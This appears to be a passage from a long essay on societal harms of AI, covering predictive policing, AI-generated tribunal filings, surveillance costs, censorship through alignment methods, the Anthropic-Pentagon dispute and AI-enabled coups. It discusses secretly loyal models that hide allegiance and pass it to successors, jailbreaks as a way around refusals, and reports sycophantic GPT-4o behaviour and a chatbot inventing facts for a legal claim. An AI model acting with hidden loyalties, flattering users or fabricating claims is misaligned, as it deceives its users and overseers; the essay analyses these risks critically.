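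Ensign and colleagues simulated policing in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. When they compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, their urn model sent all the police to the busier one, whose correct share was 56.7 percent. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where police patrol, reduced the error but did not remove it. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other US cities were using at the time. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct split.

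PredPol learns from logged incidents, so it predicts where officers and residents will log more of them. These predictions can look accurate because the patrols it directs help produce the incident reports it forecast. The police department presumably wanted to know where crime was occurring rather than where it would be logged. An alignment researcher would call this a misspecified objective, and in this case the technical fix is known.

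The fix is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If the police spend 90 percent of their days in A and 10 percent in B, they withhold from the program 90 percent of the offences that patrols discover in A and 10 percent of those in B. If crime rates are equal, A and B then contribute equally, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Offences that residents report need a separate adjustment, because they do not come from patrols. With these changes, both the urn and PredPol moved to roughly the right split in the simulations. The method only filters the program's input, so a department could use it without seeing the vendor's code.

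Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and they warn that the solution may stop working if this is false, as it often is for crime data. The solution also requires the department to keep visiting both districts. The department in the first example never goes to the second district, so it would throw away every record and learn nothing.

A police department could adopt the fix, or a city could demand it when buying the software. Either would have to defend leaving nine in ten of the offences found in the most patrolled district out of the training data, which would be awkward in public even if the case files stayed complete. The residents who get too many patrols cannot install the filter. This case is weaker evidence than Robodebt that technical work is insufficient, because a technical remedy exists and the harm appears in a model and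 in simulations. It does show that a remedy can be published, cheap and easy to install, and still depend on an institution that has little reason to adopt it.

### Institutions built for human effort

In both of these cases a public authority ran the system. Harm can also arise when thousands of private users each get the help they asked for. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) points out that public administration depends on friction. Writing an appeal or a comment on a proposed rule takes time, which limits the number to what officials can read. This balance was fragile before language models. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents.

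Language models remove most of the effort of writing public comments to a government agency. Suppose an agency's staff can read 1,000 comments, and 1,000 people send one each, so every comment is read. If one person has a model write ten different versions, she gets more attention with little extra effort, so the others do the same. Once everyone sends ten, the staff can read only a tenth of them. Each person is back to an average of one comment read, and anyone who still sends a single handwritten comment has a one in ten chance of reaching a reader. Game theorists call this a congestion game, in which each person's sensible choice slows a shared resource for everyone. This can happen even if no comment is false, toxic or against the developer's policy.

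All of the agency's options have serious drawbacks. If it uses AI to sort the comments, the system's errors will affect whose comments are considered. Detectors of machine-written text work less well after light editing, and strict filters reject comments from real citizens. Fees and complicated forms keep out spam, but also people with less money or time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reports that synthetic comments are already flooding US rulemakings and suggests that agencies at least check that a real person submitted each comment. They could also use watermarks or assess whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and weight comments accordingly. That would leave room for people who need AI to express themselves. But the weighting would depend on the same fallible detectors, and an identity check would not reduce the load if a great many real people submitted comments.

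Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for unfair dismissals and other workplace disputes, seems to be in that position. In *President's statement* (2026), its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, expected its workload to have grown by more than 70 percent in three years. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April, almost as many as the record 44,075 in the whole of the previous financial year. At that pace, the full year would bring about 52,800, a fifth more than the year before. The pressure makes it harder for the Commission to hear important cases and to decide on time, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

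Hatcher infers that AI is the main cause, because dismissal claims stopped rising and falling with the labour market at roughly the time chatbots became popular, and many applications contain recognisably AI-generated language. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports preliminary findings by the Commission that 40 to 50 percent of applicants in dismissal-related matters use AI, but that figure includes people who would have filed anyway. The Commission is also under strain because it has several very large cases to hear, has more applicants without a lawyer, and must cut about 11 percent from its budget, as Hatcher said in QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). AI has probably driven much of the growth in applications, but it is unclear how much of the delay it explains.

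It is also unclear how much of the extra work is harmful. The difficulty of applying kept out weak claims, but it also kept out workers with good claims who could not write an application or pay someone to do it. Some of the rest results from model failure. Dynamic Business reports that Hatcher told ChatGPT he had been dismissed and gave it a few facts. In under ten minutes, it produced an application and a witness statement with "a substantially-invented story", and suggested compensation of $15,000 to $40,000. An honest, well-calibrated chatbot would discourage some hopeless claims, but it would also help more people bring valid ones, which the tribunal would also have to read.

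A developer can act against one account that generates thousands of comments, much as it can suspend an account that writes phishing emails, but it has no reason to stop thousands of people who each ask for help with one claim. The Commission has mostly responded on its own. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) describes rules, in force from 20 October 2026, under which anyone who uses generative AI for a document must disclose it, verify the content and make specific declarations. The March draft also required lawyers and paid agents to link to every case they cited. The Commission hesitated to ask this of people representing themselves because they might find it difficult, which illustrates the trade-off between reducing spam and preserving access. It is also trying early phone calls to settle disputes and building AI tools for its own staff.

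This supports an objection considered by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, that societies will adapt to AI by themselves, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They answer that AI shortens the time for adaptation from decades to years. The Commission's experience fits both views, since it is adapting, but its disclosure rules arrived after about three years of rapid growth. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* mentions similar pressure at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority. Großmann suggests that developers and the affected institutions should work together on such problems. Developers could begin with realistic estimates of a claim's chances.

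### What the model did and what the company decided

Consumer chatbots are harder to classify, because the same company often builds the model, sets its goals and decides when to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after widespread complaints that it had become sycophantic. According to a summary by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that the model went beyond flattery and validated users in ways that could reinforce doubts, anger or impulsive actions.

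They suggest a general cause. Most conversations have no answer key, so training rewards replies that people find helpful and pleasant, and people usually find agreement pleasant. In one study they cite, models became markedly less accurate when users signalled that they believed a piece of misinformation. An update can therefore score well on the company's metrics even if it makes the model behave in ways the company doesn't want.

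OpenAI described the behaviour as a fault and withdrew it, so on the narrow definition this was an alignment failure. Better training and tests could have prevented it, so the case does not support the insufficiency claim. But suppose a company saw that flattery kept people talking and left the update in place. The same model would have the same effect on users, but it would now be doing what its developer wanted, like the polarising recommendation model in Korinek and Balwit's example. A sycophancy test can inform product decisions about what to reward, when to release a model and whether to withdraw it, but the company still makes those decisions.

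The same distinction applies to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose image editing people used in early 2026 to make sexualised pictures. If xAI had a rule against such edits and the model broke it, the fault was in the model, but if xAI offered an editor that accepted them, the fault was in the company's decision. Both can be true of one product at different times or for different kinds of request. Better refusals would help with the first problem, but since a model cannot verify consent, someone at the company still has to choose between refusing all edits of that kind and accepting that some will be abusive.

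A focus on how people use a system can also give its maker an excuse. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, notes that the car industry of the time spoke of "engineering, education, and enforcement". The slogan drew attention away from the design of the vehicles and the makers' responsibility for it. A company does something similar when it blames users for pictures its product readily makes. Even if safety depends on use, the maker remains responsible because it decides which uses to make easy.

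### Systems that simply fail

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many deployed systems do not work, and that researchers and policymakers too often take vendors' claims at face value. Critics who focus on the harms of working AI may therefore be focusing on the wrong problem. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Audits of hiring software often check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can predict who will do the job well. Raji and colleagues think a product's harms should be weighed against its benefits only if it works, and that a product that does not work should not be on the market.

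One scheme sorts AI failures into four groups. Some systems attempt impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's face. Others have engineering faults, break down after deployment when conditions change or users attack them, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applied this scheme to general-purpose AI and added that some faults appear only in real use, so even informative tests of a model may not reveal them.

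The objection is right about many cases, and any list of AI harms that mixes MIDAS with Robodebt should be treated with suspicion. It does not refute the insufficiency claim, which requires only that some serious harms come from working systems. It also supports technical research less than it first seems to, because no engineer can repair a system that attempts an impossible task, and the remedy is to stop using it. New York's transit authority continued a face recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent, and it would have learned nothing new from more research. The argument is also dated in one respect, since Raji and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT and thought it very premature to fear systems that work too well. The Fair Work Commission's trouble comes in large part from a tool that works well enough to write a usable application in ten minutes.

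Nobody knows what share of AI harm comes from broken systems. Raji and colleagues drew 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, out of a public database of more than 800, but they picked those in which the technology had failed, so the ratio cannot be used to estimate the share. Other incident counts, including those that Stanford University's AI Index reports each year, have similar problems. Incident databases depend heavily on what journalists notice, so a rising count may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press interest. They do not record how often people used a system without incident. A single entry can represent one embarrassing chatbot reply or the 20,000 people whom MIDAS accused. To help judge whether technical safety research is enough, each entry would also have to state what the operator had specified and whether the system did it, and for most commercial systems only the company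 has that information.

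## Surveillance: when a more accurate system does more harm

Many of the systems in the incident databases did harm by making mistakes, and better engineering would have helped the people they wrongly accused. Face recognition is a harder case because an improvement that protects people from false accusations also makes the system more useful for watching everybody else.

### Fewer false alerts, better lists

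Suppose police cameras scan 1,000,000 faces a day and compare each with photographs of 100 wanted people. All 100 walk past a camera, and the system recognises 90 of them. It also raises a false alert for 0.1 percent of the other passers-by, which is about 1,000 people. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alerts, or 8 percent, are correct. Most are false because innocent people outnumber wanted ones by about 10,000 to one.

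Engineers then cut the false-match rate to 0.001 percent without making the system miss more wanted people. (Raising the similarity score needed for an alert would also cut false matches, but the system would miss more wanted people.) The system now produces about ten false alerts a day, and 90 percent of its alerts are right.

The same authority next films a protest of 10,000 people and wants all their names, so it compares the faces with a million identity-card photographs. Each face now has 10,000 times as many chances to match the wrong person as with the list of 100. If errors grow in proportion, the older system returns ten wrong names per protester, which makes its results useless, while the improved system returns one wrong name for every ten protesters.

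| | Older system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 90% |
| Protesters correctly named | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong names on the protest list | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of names that are right | 8% | 90% |

Error rates this low are realistic. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned by live cameras in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, so errors can fall unevenly across racial groups even when the overall rate is low.

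The harm that better accuracy removes is serious. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches from a shop. Michigan State Police had searched a database with a blurry frame from the shop's security video, and face recognition software had returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo lineup. Police held him for about 30 hours for a theft he had not committed. He sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and in 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to stop making arrests based on a face recognition result alone.

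Better software might have prevented Williams's arrest, and so might a detective who asked where he was on the day of the theft. Neither would help a protester whose government wants to punish her for attending, because accurate software would identify her correctly and a careful officer would confirm the match.

### The price of reading

Korinek and Balwit point out that labour costs used to limit surveillance. This applies even more strongly to messages, because someone had to read them. Suppose ten million people each send 50 messages a day, averaging 40 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), for a total of 500 million messages and 20 billion tokens a day. When OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, a small model, in August 2025, its list price was $0.05 per million input tokens, so reading a day's messages would cost $1,000. With the full GPT-5, at $1.25 per million, it would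 cost $25,000. Having the small model output a one-token verdict on every message would add about $200.

Twenty billion tokens are roughly 15 billion words. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 15,000 words an hour, so reading the same messages would take a million working hours a day. That would require 125,000 people on eight-hour shifts, whose wages at $15 an hour would total $15 million a day.

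Accuracy also affects how many staff surveillance needs. If the model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of messages, it produces 500,000 false alarms a day, enough to occupy about 125 full-time readers. At 0.001 percent, one or two people could read them all. A better classifier would bother fewer innocent people, but it would also let a very small office watch a large country. A small office has fewer employees who might refuse or leak, which matters for coups as well as for surveillance.

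The comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability, since sorting messages is not the same as understanding them, and a conspiracy may not be apparent from any single message. It also assumes that the authority can obtain readable text. But a state would not need permission from a company such as OpenAI, because it could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Unrest and face recognition in China

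*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines whether such systems help governments control people. It combines almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 drawn from a database of news reports. Local governments bought more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

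Simply comparing places with more and fewer cameras would not show whether the purchases reduced protest, because officials who expect trouble buy more cameras. Beraja and his colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how readily people protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in face recognition than in areas that had invested little.

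Companies that won a government contract for face recognition also benefited, producing about 49 percent more software products in the following two years than before. Beraja and his colleagues conclude that political control and innovation may reinforce each other, because unrest leads governments to buy the technology and their purchases help improve it.

The purchasing result is better supported than the result about later protest. Areas that bought a lot of face recognition may also have hired more police or adopted other controls, and the weather comparison cannot fully separate the effects of these measures. News reports may also miss more protests where control is tighter. Because the study measured purchases, it cannot show how much of the effect came from recognising faces correctly and how much from people's fear of the cameras.

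Newer evidence is mostly about language models. In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool's operators claimed it sent Chinese authorities reports about protests in Western countries. OpenAI's investigators believed the tool itself ran on other companies' models, including one of Meta's open-weight models. The case shows an attempt to make surveillance cheaper. Beraja and his colleagues tried to measure whether cameras reduced protest, but nobody has done the same for this tool.

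### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Governments can also use language models to control what people read. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment methods are dual-use, meaning they can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. A method that trains a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can also train it to withhold facts about a historical massacre. Ball and Hackemann count such use as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest it.

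Ball and Hackemann describe three stages at which a developer can control a model. The first is filtering the training data, which is expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it never learned. Chinese companies filter text against lists of forbidden keywords, and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. The second stage is further training, which teaches the model what to refuse. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. In the third stage, while people are using the model, developers control it with hidden instructions or filters on its output. Journalists watched one Chinese model begin an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

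According to Ball and Hackemann, even Western models whose developers never meant to censor anything censor their answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese state control has shaped so much of the available text in that language. Private owners can use the same methods. Elon Musk had Grok changed to fit his political views, apparently by editing its hidden instructions, and after some of these edits it praised Hitler. People noticed the interference because the method was crude. A technique that let an owner change one opinion without side effects would count as progress in alignment research, but it would also make the change much harder for users to notice.

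Ball and Hackemann want the research to continue, since poorly aligned chatbots have been linked to suicides and unprotected models help criminals. They ask for tests that detect suppressed information without the developer's cooperation, disclosure of training methods at least to independent auditors, and enough competing models to give users a choice. They also consider the objection that censors have other tools, such as China's outright ban on foreign models.

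That objection weakens their case as an argument for the backfire claim. The Chinese examples show that censors use alignment methods, but not that each improvement in those methods produces more censorship. Still, improvements could plausibly have that effect. Jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's refusals, currently give people under censorship a way to reach forbidden information, and Ball and Hackemann report that some people see them as "freedom insurance". Research that stops bomb-makers from using jailbreaks also stops historians from using them. More precise refusals also make censorship easier, because the censor no longer has to spoil a useful product by blocking thousands of harmless questions.

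### Anthropic and the US defence department

Someone has to decide which purposes are acceptable for an AI system. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over that decision in two American courts. Anthropic had supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. Anthropic's policy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

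These prohibitions existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model once the department was running it.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the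 company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. The next morning a senior defence official emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for its refusal. The first was technical. Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and it was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. Better models could fix both problems. The second was that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that lawmakers had not anticipated. This objection gets stronger as models improve. US agencies can, for example, buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts going through such data by hand could follow only a few people, but a reliable model could profile everyone in it without breaking the law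 that permits the purchase.

The government's argument was about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to WFMD, a US radio station, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". On this view, elected officials, legislators and courts decide what the military may do, because voters can remove politicians but not the chief executive of a software company. A supplier's limits could also cause trouble during an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

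If mass surveillance is already illegal, Anthropic's clause should have added few restrictions on the department. The department still had reason to reject it if it did not want a company deciding what counts as mass surveillance, or if Anthropic's definition covered some lawful programmes. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A defence official, however, said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception.

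A company's right to decline business was never seriously in doubt. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the California court accepted that the department could choose any supplier. The remaining dispute was over the government's punishment of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

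The government had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to what the company does, whatever its motives.

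By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the act as requiring malicious intent.

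The two courts also disagree about the government's motives. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found no connection between the order and Anthropic's public advocacy, and attributed the order to the company's rejection of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

One designation is therefore blocked and the other is in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full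 court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The petition was still pending in late November.

A US supplier can now lose defence work because its model might refuse something the department considers lawful. If the appeals ruling stands, this affects technical safety research, because training models to refuse is one of the field's main products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the California ruling in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), but objected that Congress had left people's privacy to depend on "the whims of private companies". A limit that Anthropic sets can disappear with a new contract, a new chief executive or a switch to another vendor. A statute would bind every supplier and the department, and would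 answer the government's complaint that nobody elected Anthropic.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union has passed such a statute for face recognition, though it leaves large areas open. Article 5 of its AI Act bans several practices whether or not the technology works well. It prohibits building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage. It also bans using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation, although it exempts some labelling of lawfully acquired data. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from people's faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

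The best-known ban covers police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people from a distance, live or with only a short delay. There are three exceptions, and the use must be strictly necessary for one of them:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
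- finding or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They need a national law that allows it, an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, and permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission, but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

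In the worked example, these rules would allow police to search live for the 100 wanted people only if each search met the conditions. They would forbid police from identifying all the protesters as they marched. But if police filmed the march and searched the video the next day, the ban on real-time identification would not apply, and the search would fall under separate rules for high-risk systems. Those rules generally require authorisation and forbid untargeted searches without any link to a crime, but they take effect later than Article 5. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

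In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies. The law was aimed at Budapest Pride and set fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Civil rights groups argued that it broke the AI Act, because attending a march is not one of the serious crimes the Act lists. A very large crowd marched in June anyway, and police later said they would not take action against participants. Article 5 had not stopped Hungary from passing the law, and the size of the crowd may have done more to protect the marchers.

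### Benefits and technical protections

The exceptions in Article 5 exist because accurate identification can do a lot of good. The Metropolitan Police attribute 962 arrests to live face recognition in the same year as the ten false alerts. Without it, police looking for a suspect may stop many people who fit a vague description, which is less effective and more intrusive. Where courts are independent and the watchlist is short, better accuracy probably reduces harm overall. This section is about what happens when those conditions fail, and we can't tell from an error rate whether they hold.

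Engineers can build some of the conditions into a system. A camera network can immediately delete every face that does not match the watchlist, so that those faces cannot be searched after a protest. It can also cap the length of the list and keep a log that auditors can inspect. These measures work well against a careless officer or a curious employee, but less well against the authority that owns the network, which can usually turn them off.

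Model refusals leave the decision to the developer instead. A refusal can stop an official from using a commercial chatbot to compile a list of dissidents, but the official can still switch to another supplier or to an open-weight model without safety training. The safeguards on Claude also varied with the customer. The ordinary commercial version can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The government version only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, as the California court noted.

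Encryption is the strongest of these protections because it does not depend on the good intentions of whoever runs the network. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the authority could not read the 20 billion tokens in the example. It could still see who wrote to whom and when, and it could break into a phone or require software that scans messages before encrypting them. It could also put pressure on the company that provides the encryption, without breaking the encryption itself. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new users in Britain after the British government had reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data.

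## Concentration of power: who commands a system that obeys

A government that can watch everybody still needs people to act on what it sees, and those people can refuse. AI that reliably obeys could do much of their work instead. Power might then concentrate through the market, if everyone comes to depend on a few companies' systems. A small group might seize power, using machines in place of the soldiers and officials that coups have always needed. Or most people might gradually lose power without anyone seizing it, because firms and states no longer need their work. There are good figures on the market, but the other two possibilities rest on history and argument, since nobody has yet taken over a country with AI.

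### Owners and tenants

A developer pays the cost of training a model once, no matter how many people use it. Suppose training costs $1 billion. A company with 100 million customers must recover $10 from each, while a company with one million must recover $1,000 from each for an equally good model. The larger company can undercut the smaller one or spend more on its next model. It also sees more conversations in which users correct the model's mistakes, and it can train on them.

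Computing power is a further barrier because a newcomer has to pay for it before having any customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The data behind these estimates are incomplete. Epoch also converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing peak speeds, which only roughly reflect how useful a chip is in practice.

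The largest cloud and internet companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the main suppliers listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

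| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | the company itself |

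No developer is far ahead of all the others, and most of the intervals overlap. Much of the world's AI computing power also goes to other users and purposes, such as choosing which advertisements people see. But the leaders' computing power is growing quickly. OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in two years, and Epoch AI expects the top developers may take a much larger share of the world total within a few years.

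Revenue helps pay for this growth. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Few organisations could raise that much before they had customers.

These figures show that the market is hard to enter, but they don't show that anyone can use it to rule over other people. A cloud company that cut off a developer would lose a large customer, and the developer could look for another supplier. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI division. This protection weakens when chips are scarce, because owners can then choose whom to serve. Even then, companies with market power normally remain subject to courts, tax offices and police. The more serious worry is that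 the people who run a company or a government might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

### What rulers have needed from other people

Until now, even dictators have depended on many other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains a government. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers, the police and soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders.

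In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove these restraints. They identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to them. A president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election could give such systems orders that a human army might refuse.
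- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its official users. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on, perhaps to systems that the armed forces later bought.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have much better AI for planning, hacking, designing weapons or persuading the public than anyone who might try to stop them.

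In all three cases the danger comes from people and doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own. A system with a singular loyalty could be technically safe in the sense that it reliably does what its operator intends. A secretly loyal system, by contrast, works against the company that built it and the customers who paid for it, and better testing might expose it.

An illegal order is more likely to stay secret when fewer people carry it out. Suppose each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the order. With *n* participants, the chance that it stays hidden is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.004 percent for 1,000 people and 82 percent for 20. A leader who can replace 980 of the 1,000 people with obedient machines can therefore give an order that will probably stay secret, when it would otherwise almost certainly leak.

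This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, but officials in one organisation share the same bosses, fears and beliefs. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole organisation is too frightened to talk, and that otherwise each member has a 2 percent chance of exposing the order. Each member's average chance is still 1 percent, but the order stays hidden about half the time among 1,000 people, and 83 percent of the time among 20. A large staff is a much weaker safeguard when its members all behave alike. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years although officials had received advice that it might be illegal.

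Copies of one AI model are likely to be more alike than any group of officials. If 1,000 copies receive the same unlawful order in the same circumstances, they will mostly respond in the same way, so they provide little more protection than one participant would. The similarity can also make refusal harder to get around. A commander can replace officers who refuse an order with more willing ones, but if a model has been well trained to refuse unlawful orders, the next copy will refuse too. The safeguard then depends on how the model was trained and who can retrain it.

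Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for coups and to train systems to follow them. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no leader has them alone. Some of this work is technical, but a government has to accept it. In the Anthropic case, a US appeals court counted trained refusals against the supplier. A military that buys only models without such refusals would get the kind of obedience that makes a singular loyalty possible.

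The calculation leaves out a good deal, including the fact that exposure does not always stop a coup. Most coups become public as soon as troops appear in the streets, and their success then depends on whether other units, officials and citizens go along. AI could reduce a plotter's need for these people too, but only once machines can do much of the physical work of controlling a country, and armies still consist mainly of people. The scenario is a warning about future systems, and the best evidence for it is that people who refused orders have often mattered in the past.

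### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. They give two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. The first is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions cannot work without people, so even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has to keep them healthy enough to work and content enough to pay taxes.

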